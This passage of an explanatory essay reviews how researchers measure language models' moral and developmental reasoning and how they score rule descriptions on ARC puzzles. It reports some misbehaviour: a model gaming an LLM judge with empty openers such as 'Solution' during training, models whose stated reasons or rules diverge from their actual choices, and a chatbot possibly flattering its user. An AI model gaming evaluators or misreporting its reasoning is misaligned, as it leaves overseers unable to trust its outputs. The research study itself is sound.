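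The statistics for this consistency are also unclear. The main text reports a consistency coefficient above 0.90 for every model (human values are typically below 0.60), but the description of a chart in the appendix refers to a notably low value for DeepSeek V3.1.

The human reference is also approximate. Its round figures draw partly on the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should save and did not sort their reasons into Kohlberg's stages. The researchers compared the models with this reference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. They report that the models' values range from about 0.20 to 0.76 in one place, but that all are above 0.60 in another, with an average of 0.71. The pooled percentages in the table above give about 0.36, though individual models can differ from people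 more than the pool does. The models clearly use postconventional arguments more often than most people do, but these figures do not establish by how much.

### A test with meaningless statements

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people. In *DIT2* (1999), Rest, Narvaez and colleagues observed that the people in Kohlberg's interviews talked like the philosopher John Rawls, while those in the interviews of Carol Gilligan, a critic of Kohlberg, talked like gender feminists. They suspected that people explaining their moral judgments often repeat what they understand of current psychological theories. This risk is greater with a language model, whose training text probably includes Rawls, Gilligan and Kohlberg's scoring criteria.

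James Rest's Defining Issues Test (DIT), first published in 1974, follows each dilemma with 12 short statements of things someone might consider, such as whether a law is getting in the way of a basic right. Instead of giving an explanation, the person rates the importance of every statement and then ranks the top four, which receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The P-score is the percentage of these points that go to statements from Stages 5 and 6. Someone who ranks such statements first and third in every dilemma gives them 6 of the 10 points each time, for a P-score of 60.

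A few of the statements sound impressive but are meaningless, such as "Whether the totality of justice exceeds its own foundations" (an invented example). According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, each ordinary statement gives just enough of an argument for people to fill in the rest from their existing moral ideas. A meaningless statement has no argument to fill in, so people should pass over it, but someone who chooses statements for their lofty sound will rank it highly.

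The original test had five meaningless statements spread over six dilemmas. Rest and colleagues discarded the results of anyone who gave these statements 8 or more points in total, about twice the total expected from random ranking. For the revised test, the DIT-2, they discarded only results with totals above 10.

Tanmay and colleagues gave seven models, released between 2020 and 2023, five of the original dilemmas and four new ones. GPT-3 had a P-score of 29.84, about what random ranking would give (30.56). It often chose the first, third, fifth and seventh statements, whatever they were about. GPT-4 scored 55.68, within the usual range for graduate students (53 to 63) and above the range for average adults (40 to 46).

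The models' scores varied across the nine dilemmas, and on two of them no model did better than random ranking. GPT-4 did very well on a dilemma about a student newspaper and poorly on a new one about a teacher in India, who can rent a house in a vegetarian neighbourhood only if he hides that he eats meat. If GPT-4 had simply preferred postconventional language wherever it appeared, its scores should have been more even.

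In August 2025, Han and Chua gave the DIT-2 to four newer models, ten times each (*Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, 2026). The average P-scores were 57.6 for Claude 4.1, 59.4 for ChatGPT 4o, 63.0 for Claude 4 and 63.8 for ChatGPT 5. All four fell into the "postconventional–consolidated" category, meaning they clearly preferred statements from the highest stages. Claude 4.1 scored lower than Claude 4, so newer versions do not always score higher.

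Neither study reports how the models ranked the meaningless statements, which is the result that would matter most here. Han and Chua do give each chatbot an average score for statements from Stages 2 and 3, another for Stage 4 and a third for Stages 5 and 6, and for all four chatbots these scores add up to 100. ChatGPT 5, for example, has 14.8, 21.4 and 63.8. If the scores are percentages of all ranking points, the chatbots gave no points to meaningless statements in any run. But the researchers may have removed those statements before calculating the percentages, in which case the totals don't show how the chatbots ranked them.

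If the chatbots did avoid the nonsense items, they were not choosing by sound alone. This would still be limited evidence of moral reasoning, because recognising a good consideration in a list is easier than building an argument on it. Researchers have also used the DIT in hundreds of studies, so the models' training text may contain discussions of its dilemmas and of which answers score well.

### When the reasons and the choice disagree

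The most direct evidence for ventriloquism comes from the models' choices. Kasat and colleagues found that some models justified their answers in the language of Stages 5 and 6 but made choices that better fitted Stages 3 and 4, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling". It was strongest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B and weakest in two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. For most models, reasons and choices broadly agreed. The overall association between them was 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

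A mismatch between a model's argument and its choice is, in principle, better evidence than a high stage because it compares two parts of the same answer and needs no human baseline. A model that argues for one choice and makes another has failed to use its own argument, however well phrased. But only some of the models showed this mismatch, so it does not support a general claim that language models are moral ventriloquists.

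It also depends on how the researchers assigned a stage to a choice. Their charts sort choices into rule-breaking and rule-following, and label the rule-breaking ones "principled". But in Kohlberg's theory the stage depends on the reasons, and postconventional reasons can support following a rule. Someone might argue that Heinz should not steal the drug because other dying patients have the same right to it, and none of them could accept a rule that gave it to whoever stole it first. This argument is postconventional and fits its conclusion, but a scheme that pairs high-stage reasoning with rule-breaking would count it as a mismatch.

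The doctor's dilemma has the same difficulty. Following the rule there presumably means telling the patient the truth, which respect for the patient's dignity would also support. Some of the apparent decoupling may therefore be sound reasoning that leads to a law-abiding choice. Checking this would require reading the answers to see whether the stated reasons favour the option the model rejected. Kasat and colleagues suggest a cleaner test for future work, using dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the logically correct one.

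In 2024, Nunes and colleagues found a related gap in older models, according to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026). They compared the models' abstract principles with their judgments of concrete cases and called the discrepancies "moral hypocrisy". A model might, for instance, rate loyalty as unimportant in general but harshly condemn a particular act of disloyalty. This is close to a paired test, because the researchers elicited the principle and its application separately. But people are often inconsistent in this way too, and developers have since replaced those models.

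In a later experiment, reported in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose whom to save, such as a boy or an elderly man. The model reasoned before choosing in one condition, and in the other it chose first and then explained its choice.

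An LLM judge sorted the reasons into eight consequentialist types, which appeal to results such as the number of lives saved, and eight deontological types, which appeal to duties and principles such as treating everyone equally. Consequentialist reasons led by 5 percentage points on average when the models reasoned before answering, and by 23 points when they explained their answers afterwards.

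Whether the models reasoned or chose first also affected their choices. Samway and colleagues measured how far the models favoured the larger group, on a scale from 0 (always saving the single person) to 1 (always saving the larger group). The average was 0.79 when the models reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. So when the models explained themselves afterwards, they appealed more to consequences but favoured the larger group less. This is possible because an appeal to consequences can also favour the smaller group, as when a model saves one doctor instead of five criminals because the doctor will do more good in future.

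Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that chooses first relies on learned associations between kinds of people and their worth, then constructs a justification. The result is consistent with this, but it does not show that a model gives different reasons for the same decision. The two conditions were separate runs with different choices, so the justifications would have to differ too. A stronger test would compare only the dilemmas in which a model made the same choice both times.

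Across the models, the types of reason given before a choice correlated more strongly with that choice than the types given afterwards. The stage a judge assigns to an explanation written after the decision may therefore reveal little about how the model reached it.

Samway and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with similar ordinary models, which they asked to reason before choosing. All six reasoning models favoured the larger group more than their counterparts, and five gave a higher share of consequentialist reasons. The exception, DeepSeek R1, gave slightly fewer such reasons than DeepSeek V3. In the other five pairs, the reasons and choices shifted in the same direction, which fits the smaller mismatch that Kasat and colleagues found in their reasoning models.

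## Sentence completions scored for adult development

Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give for their moral judgments. The psychologist Robert Kegan described a broader sequence of stages in how people make sense of any experience. When researchers applied his five stages to language models in 2026, most newer models' answers scored at Stage 4 or slightly above. Another language model assigned those scores, so their meaning depends partly on what influences a model's scoring.

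### What a person can step back from

In Kegan's theory, people at each stage of development can examine what governed their judgment at the stage before. Suppose Ana works every weekend because her colleagues expect it. If disappointing them simply feels wrong to her, she is what Kegan calls "subject" to their expectations, which shape her judgment but which she cannot yet examine. If she can ask whether the expectations are fair, they have become an "object" that she can weigh against her own idea of a good life. Later still, she may be able to examine that idea too.

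The last column of this table completes the sentence "A person believes a decision their group supports is wrong; they will…" with invented answers.

| Stage | Cannot yet step back from | Can examine | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Their own needs and interests | Passing impulses | "keep quiet unless it costs them something." |
| 3 | The expectations of people who matter to them | Their own needs and interests | "feel torn, and go along so as not to let the others down." |
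| 4 | Their own system of values | Other people's expectations | "say so, because they have to live by their own principles." |
| 5 | The interplay between systems of values | Their own system of values | "say so, and ask what the disagreement reveals about their own principles." |

Stage 1, in which immediate impulses dominate, is rare in adults. Most adults are at Stage 3 or 4, and raters use labels such as 3/4 for people in transition. Stage 5 roughly corresponds to metasystematic reasoning in Commons's scheme, because it involves comparing whole systems of values.

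The people in the last two rows do the same thing, so their behaviour alone would not reveal their stage, and one sentence may not either. Someone who says "I have to live by my principles" may have worked those principles out herself, or may be repeating a phrase her friends admire. The standard method is therefore the Subject–Object Interview, a 60- to 90-minute conversation about times when the person felt, for example, angry, torn or successful. The interviewer can ask what would be so bad about giving up a principle. A certified coder then scores the conversation.

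### Twenty unfinished sentences

Interviews of this kind are too slow for comparing dozens of models. In *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, Xiao Xiao, Hayoun Noh and Mar Gonzalez-Franco use a written substitute, the Developmental Sentence Completion Test. It has 20 unfinished sentences covering ten kinds of situation, such as conflict, success and loss. Half are in the first person ("When both choices feel right…") and half are about someone else ("A person works very hard on something important, but it fails…"). Respondents may finish each sentence with a word, a phrase or a paragraph.

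The format comes from older tests, such as Jane Loevinger's 36-item Sentence Completion Test, but Xiao and colleagues dropped its questions about sex, gender roles and family. They do not offer their test as a replacement for the interview, and they treat a stage as a property of a set of answers. They scored answers simulated to fit a stage, answers from real people, and answers that models gave as themselves.

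### Answers written to fit a stage

The simulated answers were based on 23 profiles of people from the literature on adult development, each with a known stage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the test six times in the character of each person, which gave 138 sets of answers. Twelve models, including Gemini, then tried to identify the intended stage of each set. Two people with basic training in Kegan's theory did the same for 46 of the sets.

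| Rater | All sets | Clear stages | Transitional stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 100% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 78.3% | 100% | 54.5% |
| Human raters | 65.2% | 91.3% | 39.1% |
| Mistral 3 Large | 48.6% | 73.6% | 21.2% |

The human raters were never more than half a stage from the intended label. When they missed, they usually rated the set too high, even though the researchers used the lower of the two ratings for each set.

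The three perfect scores could mean that these models identify developmental stages better than people do, or only that the writer and the judges share the same stage descriptions. Gemini and the other models were probably all trained on Kegan's books and the commentary on them. If Gemini writes what those texts would lead a reader to expect from someone at Stage 3/4, Claude can recognise it, while a person with a short rating guide may not. Some models may even have been trained on the original cases, since several profiles come from Kegan's 1994 book *In Over Our Heads*. If shared descriptions explain the perfect scores, the scores show that models can turn a description into text and the text back into a description, but not that real people at Stage 3/4 write like this.

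To prevent this, Xiao and colleagues say they prompted Gemini to avoid obvious verbal cues to the stage, but the prompt they print is less specific. It asks for "mostly plain language", but also for answers that reflect the person's developmental stage. Plain language can still reveal a stage, as "I have to stay true to myself" does.

The human results also suggest that shared descriptions are not the whole explanation. People identified nine in ten of the clear stages, so they could also recognize signs of a stage in the text. The simulated answers were also unusually uniform, which would make their stage easy to identify whoever wrote them. When Gemini rated the 20 answers separately, it placed nearly every answer from a Stage 4 character at Stage 4, whereas real people's answers varied. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the test to people whose stage a certified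 coder had already scored from an interview.

### Answers from 83 people

The researchers next gave the test to 83 volunteers, four in five of whom used chatbots daily. Three trained people rated each set of answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated them too. The models' rating matched the human label exactly in 46.3 per cent of cases and came within half a stage in 82.9 per cent. (Both percentages fit 82 respondents, not 83.)

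Disagreement among the human raters may explain much of the drop from 100 per cent. All three raters agreed on 23 people, two agreed on 52, and all three differed on 8. These counts imply that two raters gave the same label about 49 per cent of the time on average, and a model could hardly match such inconsistent labels much more often than that.

The figure for near misses is weaker than it looks because most respondents were at similar stages. Of the 75 people with a majority label, 63 were at Stage 3, 3/4 or 4, so labelling every respondent "Stage 3/4" would have come within half a stage for 84 per cent of them. The models did distinguish between respondents, though. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which a constant guess scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, was 0.49. Pairs of human raters ranged from 0.49 to 0.81, so the models agreed with the human label about as well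 as the two raters who agreed least with each other.

The models gave slightly lower ratings than the human raters, with a mean stage of 3.44 against 3.62. Participants' usual chatbots gave higher ratings than the human raters when participants asked them for an assessment based on their past conversations. For the 69 people with complete results, the chatbots' mean was 4.15, while the human raters' mean from the questionnaire was 3.67. The two sets of ratings hardly agreed (a kappa of 0.02). Xiao and colleagues attribute the inflation mainly to the use of conversations as evidence. But the rater changed as well as the evidence, and a chatbot may flatter its own user.

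### Twenty-nine models answering as themselves

In the last experiment, 29 models completed the test without playing a character. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each model's answers three times, and no human rated them. Gemini placed Claude Opus 4.6 at Stage 5, three models at Stage 4/5, fifteen at Stage 4, six at Stage 3/4, three at Stage 3, and GPT-3.5 Turbo at Stage 2. Large models averaged 3.97 and small, fast ones averaged 3.55. Ratings rose with release date in both groups.

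Gemini rates newer models' completions of the same sentences at higher stages. This is evidence that the way models write has changed, but not that they can do what a Stage 5 answer describes. Gemini's explanation for Claude's rating mentions "a deep comfort with paradox", which a model can express without resolving a paradox. Someone at Stage 5 should be able to notice when another system of values exposes a fault in her own, and then revise hers. The test doesn't give models a fault to find, so checking for this ability would require scoring how they perform on a task instead of how they word their answers.

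Gemini gave the lowest rating, Stage 2, to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had answered with single words such as "Disappointed" and "Negotiate", as the instructions allowed. Under the guide for human raters, ratings of very brief answers deserve less confidence, because a person at any stage might write "Disappointed". The upward trend in ratings may therefore partly reflect fuller answers from newer models, since the published analysis relates the ratings to release date and model type but does not adjust for answer length.

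Relying on one judge also risks favouritism. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that LLM judges were biased towards their own answers and those of related models, even after adjusting for length. Gemini shows no obvious sign of this here, since it rated its own answers at Stage 4, below those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Xiao and colleagues also raise the possibility that models whose own answers score high rate other people's answers highly, but their first experiment gives this little support. Claude Opus 4.6, whose own answers were rated highest, made no mistakes in rating the simulated people, while GPT-5 Mini, whose own answers were at Stage 3/4, rated 17.4 per cent of them too high.

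### What sways an LLM judge

Some judges give credit to answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yulai Zhao, Haolin Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that went wrong in this way. An LLM judge compared a model's answers with correct reference answers to reward those that matched. The model began to write only openers such as "Solution", and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers then tried ten empty responses on a range of judges. The table shows the share of these responses that each of five judges accepted as correct on school arithmetic problems.

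| Judge | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | A single colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 86.6% | 89.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 34.0% | 37.3% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 53.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.6% | 6.4% | 15.0% |

A colon worked as well on Qwen and Llama as the phrases did, so impressive wording can't explain their mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen's average error rate on these problems fell from 87.6 per cent to zero. Qwen may have been solving the problems itself and comparing its own answer, rather than the response, with the reference. Wording did matter for GPT-4o and o1, where a promise to work step by step was about twice as effective as a colon. These rates don't carry over to stage scoring, which has no reference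 answer, but they show that a judge can fail to detect that a response contains no reasoning.

Words that imitate reflection can also affect which of two answers a model chooses. For *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Qian Wang, Zhanzhi Lou and colleagues had models judge pairs of answers with "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" inserted between them. This shifted DeepSeek-V3, as well as the reasoning model R1, towards the later answer. The researchers suggest that the models treated the first answer as a draft and the second as a conclusion.

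*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) is the oldest of these studies and the closest to the worry about stages. It had language models repeat an experiment in which 198 people rated how profound various statements were, including grand-sounding ones with no clear meaning. The models' ratings were too generous. The models included GPT-4 and several much smaller ones, so the result is weak evidence about models used as judges in 2026.

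Formatting strongly affects more recent judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, lists and similar formatting. Each model's score is the share of choices for the formatted answer minus the share for plain prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Formatting may make an answer easier to read, but two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57 per cent of the time, while four of the five models chose it between 73 and 97 per cent of the time on the same pairs.

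Length has a less consistent effect. On the same scale, Soumik found a preference for longer answers of 0.44 in Llama 3.3 and 0.40 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost none in GPT-4o, and a slight preference for shorter answers in Claude Sonnet 4. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, human judges also favoured longer answers, with a bias of 12.9 per cent compared with 17.3 per cent for LLM judges.

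Human scorers can also reward polish when their scoring rules give points for it. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three Korean literature students gave essays by language models 18 points more out of 100, on average, than essays by school students. Correct spelling and a suitable register accounted for 45 per cent of the difference. The study had only six student essays, but its scoring scheme evidently gave many points for things language models do easily.

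The best evidence that a careful design can resist these influences comes from a test much like sentence completion. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, studied students' short answers about how to handle difficult situations, such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project. In their system, GPT-5-series models identify relevant features of an answer, and a statistical formula fitted to human ratings turns these into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 answers and scored them again:

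- restating the scenario made the answers 77 per cent longer and left the average score practically unchanged;
- repeating the whole answer lowered the score by 0.24 standard deviations;
- adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised it by 0.16 standard deviations;
- rewriting the answers from about a third-grade to a thirteenth-grade reading level moved the average from 2.89 to 3.22.

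These effects are small, and the simplest versions may have lost some content. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they examined only their own system. Still, their method would be useful for the Kegan ratings, which have not been tested this way. Researchers could rewrite a Stage 3 answer in the vocabulary of Stage 5, and a Stage 5 answer in plain words, without changing either answer's assumptions. If the judge responds to structure, it should assign each answer the same stage as before.

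### Remedies

The most successful remedy for empty answers was retraining. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences from model solutions, labelled them as wrong answers and added them to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The retrained judges accepted each empty response at most 5.4 per cent of the time on any set of questions, and usually never. The smaller of the two judges still agreed closely with human graders. Removing the question was less dependable. It worked on arithmetic but reduced Qwen's error rate only from 62 to 50 per cent on open-ended questions. A judge scoring developmental stage would also need to see the unfinished sentences.

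Asking the same judge several times helps little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a small judge's accuracy rose only from 46.3 per cent with one vote to 48.2 per cent with five, because the votes shared errors. Gemini's three ratings of each model have the same weakness.

Evidence is mixed on whether models judge better when they reason first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning made judges more consistent under every bias tested, including the bias towards length. But when Zhao and colleagues combined step-by-step judging with a vote over five attempts, the larger Qwen judge's acceptance of empty answers fell from 67 to 51 per cent, while the smaller one's rose from 13 to 40 per cent. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which tested cognitive biases in general rather than judging, found no reasoning model less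 biased than its ordinary counterpart across four model families.

Warnings in the prompt work for some biases. When Wang and colleagues attributed the wrong answer to the majority, telling judges to ignore popular opinion raised average accuracy by 19 percentage points on one set of questions. A similar warning about answer order changed average accuracy by at most 2 points, and answer-order bias is the one closest to the "let me think" effect. Soumik had more success by having the judge reason step by step, score five separate criteria and repeat the comparison with the answers in reverse order. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 points, though this measures overall agreement and not the bias towards formatting.

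Separate criteria are probably the most useful of these ideas for stage scoring. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring schemes that replace one overall verdict with yes-or-no questions that anyone can check. To replace a single Kegan stage score, a researcher could ask whether an answer states one of the respondent's own principles, whether it gives a case where that principle fails, and whether it changes the principle as a result. An answer such as "I hold my values lightly" would meet none of these criteria.

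## Stating the rule behind a visual puzzle

Scores for moral or adult development depend on how a judge reads someone's prose. Performance on a puzzle with a single correct solution is easier to score, because a program can check the answer. If solvers also state the rule behind their solution, researchers can compare the description with the performance. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a model can't take the description from a textbook, as it can when defining a haiku.

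### Puzzles made of coloured grids

The computer scientist François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this invented example, each number stands for a colour and 0 is the black background.

```
Demonstration            Test
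input      output        input
0 2 0      0 0 0         7 0 0
0 0 0      0 0 0         0 0 0
3 3 0      3 3 0         0 5 5
0 0 0      0 0 0         0 0 0
0 0 4      0 0 0         0 0 6
```

The top and bottom shapes disappear, so the 7 and the 6 become 0 and the two 5s stay. But someone who thought the rule was to delete single cells would produce the same grid. Real puzzles have several demonstrations, which exclude many alternative rules but rarely all of them.

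One right answer is therefore weak evidence that the solver has grasped the idea behind a puzzle. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) addresses this by grouping puzzles by concept. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and three test grids per puzzle. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only objects of the same shape. In another, the solver must keep only lines that run in the same direction. A solver who gets most of the ten sameness puzzles right probably understands sameness in general. With three attempts at each of the 480 test grids, people averaged 91 per cent and GPT-4 averaged 19 per cent.

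### Scoring the rule as well as the grid

By 2025, reasoning models could match people at producing the output grids. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined whether the models did this by finding the intended concepts. They asked each model for an output grid and a rule in words, and showed it the puzzles either as rows of digits or as images. The human results came from Moskvichev and colleagues' participants, who saw images and described their rule after solving a puzzle.

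Members of the research team then sorted the rules into three categories. Applied to the invented puzzle above, they would work like this:

- **correct and intended:** "Remove the top and bottom shapes."
- **correct but unintended:** "Remove every shape that has only one cell." This fits the demonstration but misses the concept of top and bottom.
- **incorrect:** "Remove the top shape." This does not fit the demonstration.

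When four coders classified the same 192 rules independently, any two of them agreed on about 85 per cent.

The next table gives results for one attempt per test grid, with models set to medium reasoning effort and able to run Python code. The shares of intended rules for text are calculated from the paper's breakdown of its results.

| | Right grid, text | Intended rule, text | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images |
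|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73% | not known |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 got 99 more grids right than Claude Sonnet 4, but the two models stated the intended rule almost equally often (275 and 276 times). Comparing only the grids would make o3 look much better at abstraction. When the puzzles were given as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

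The researchers had no rules from people who got the grid wrong, so they could compare people with models only on right grids.

| Rule given with a right grid | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People, images | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

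Beger and colleagues emphasise that about 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. But coders could not classify some of the human rules, often because they were too unclear. If all of those had been unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26 per cent. That is unlikely, since people can describe the intended rule unclearly, but the true difference could be well below 20 points.

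People and models also received the puzzles in different forms. A person looking at a picture sees shapes, while a model given rows of digits has to work out which digits belong together. People's rules mentioned objects more often than models' rules did, and mentioned cells, rows and numbers less often. People might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits, but nobody has tested this.

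### Right grids from shortcuts

One puzzle showed a stack of overlapping shapes, and the solver had to identify the one at the bottom. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colour with the lowest density (the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them). This works when the shapes are solid, because a shape loses cells wherever another covers it. The rule fitted the demonstrations and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids too.

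Claude's rule would fail on a slightly different stack, such as a plus sign of five cells lying on a solid square of 25. Nothing covers the plus sign, but it fills only 56 per cent of its 3 × 3 box, while 80 per cent of the square is still visible. The rule would therefore pick the plus sign, which is on top.

Other shortcuts relied on the numbers used as arbitrary labels for colours. In a puzzle about above and below, o3 picked out a colour because it had the largest number, when the intended clue was its position. In both demonstrations, the right colour happened to have the higher number.

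When o3 stated the intended rule for a text puzzle, its grid was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when it stated an unintended shortcut that fitted the demonstrations. Gemini's figures were almost identical, at 95 and 54 per cent. Shortcuts were most common in some of the hardest groups of puzzles, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the coders' distinction between intended and unintended rules clearly reflected more than a preference for human wording.

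An unintended rule can still be abstract, however. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini proposed deleting any magenta cell next to a black area that reaches the border of the grid. The coders counted this as a shortcut, but having an unbroken path to the border is a reasonable mathematical definition of being outside. The rule's weakness is that it checks one cell at a time, so it would delete the eight edge cells of a solid 3 × 3 magenta block outside the container and leave the centre.

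### Right rules with wrong grids

In a real puzzle like the invented one above, o3 received the grids as images and proposed deleting the "highest and lowest coloured components" and keeping the rest unchanged. This is the intended rule, but o3 produced the wrong grid. Across all the image puzzles, o3 stated an intended rule for 28 per cent of the grids it got wrong.

Much of this apparent gap between describing and performing comes from visual errors. Models often misjudged the size of a grid or put a shape slightly out of place. The researchers found errors of this kind in 49 per cent of o3's answers to image puzzles, 60 per cent of Claude's and 77 per cent of Gemini's. A model might make these mistakes even if it had understood the puzzle.

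When the puzzles are given as text, the models don't have to interpret an image, and the gap between stating the intended rule and producing the right grid nearly disappears for two of the three. Only 11 of o3's 275 intended rules and 11 of Gemini's 221 came with a wrong grid. Claude had 64 such cases out of 276, but up to 20 of these may have been right grids in the wrong format, such as rows with commas between the numbers. On these puzzles, a model that could state the intended rule could usually apply it. Models more often made the opposite error, producing the right grid without stating the intended rule.

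### Whether the stated rule is the rule used

All of this assumes that the rule a model states is related to how it found the grid. A model might solve a puzzle one way and describe another, as researchers have found when a model explains how it did arithmetic.

Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the change in the grid that came with it. When the puzzles were presented as text, the rule matched the change in 98.1 per cent of cases for o3, 94.5 per cent for Gemini and 92.4 per cent for Claude. The researchers conclude that the stated rules generally reflect the reasoning behind the grids.

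When a model's grid is correct, a stated rule that fits it is only limited evidence that the model used that rule, because different rules can produce the same grid. In the invented puzzle, a model could delete single cells and then report that it had removed the top and bottom shapes, and the reported rule would still fit.

A wrong grid is better evidence of which rule a model used than a correct one. In 61 text puzzles, o3 stated a shortcut that fitted the demonstrations, and its grid was wrong. If a shortcut leads to one particular wrong grid and the model produces that grid, it very probably used the shortcut or something equivalent. o3's stated rules for text puzzles failed to fit its grids in only about nine cases, so in most of the 61 the wrong grid was probably the one the shortcut leads to. There is therefore better evidence that models use the shortcuts they state than that they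 use the intended rules they state.

A stated rule also describes only one attempt, and a model that finds the intended rule on one attempt may use a shortcut on the same puzzle in another. When the researchers ran 48 of the tests three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases.

### More tests for each rule

Testing a solver on more grids for the same puzzle can also expose shortcuts, without relying on the solver's own account. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 concepts. They reviewed 1,600 of these by hand and gave eight newer open-weight models (which anyone can download) ten test grids for each puzzle.

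The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23 per cent. Someone who fully understood a rule should be able to apply it to all ten grids, though they might slip on a large one. If Qwen had an independent 63 per cent chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten for only about 1 per cent of the puzzles. So it seems to have had a dependable rule for some puzzles and a partial or unstable one for many more.

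Qwen did best on "center" (83 per cent). It did worst on "count" (33 per cent) and "same and different" (36 per cent), which require comparing objects instead of locating them. Mondorf and colleagues did not code the models' stated rules or test people on the new puzzles, so it isn't clear how many of the failures came from shortcuts or how well people would have done.

The researchers did examine the numerical states that represent each puzzle inside the models after the demonstrations. In Qwen's middle layers, two puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or removing objects, had more similar states than two puzzles with different operations in 73 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. For puzzles with the same concept, the figure was 64 per cent. The model therefore grouped puzzles by more than the look of individual grids, but the groupings matched the operations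 more closely than the concepts the designers had in mind. The researchers have not shown that the model uses these groupings to reach its answers.

### More uses for each rule

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) adapted the potemkin benchmark to ARC and tested the largest commercial models of early 2026. Besides solving a puzzle in the usual way, a model had to use its rule in five other ways: write the rule as a computer program, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The table shows results for 400 public puzzles from the first ARC collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, and for 50 new ones.

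| | Right grid, public | All five uses, public | Right grid, new | All five uses, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |

Some of the drop is unavoidable, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. The models also ran mostly on low reasoning effort, and higher settings might have raised the scores. But the added difficulty of passing five tests can't alone explain why the ranking changes. Kimi K2.5 produced the fewest correct grids on the public puzzles, but it passed all five tests about as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

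The program is the most useful part of the test because it describes the rule in a form a computer can check. Beger and colleagues took the cases in which a model's program solved all of a puzzle's examples and compared the program's output with the model's other answers. When another answer was wrong, the program's output matched it only 21 per cent of the time, which they present as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. However, the output of a fully correct program could never match a wrong answer, so the 21 per cent mostly shows how often the program had a flaw that the examples did not reveal.

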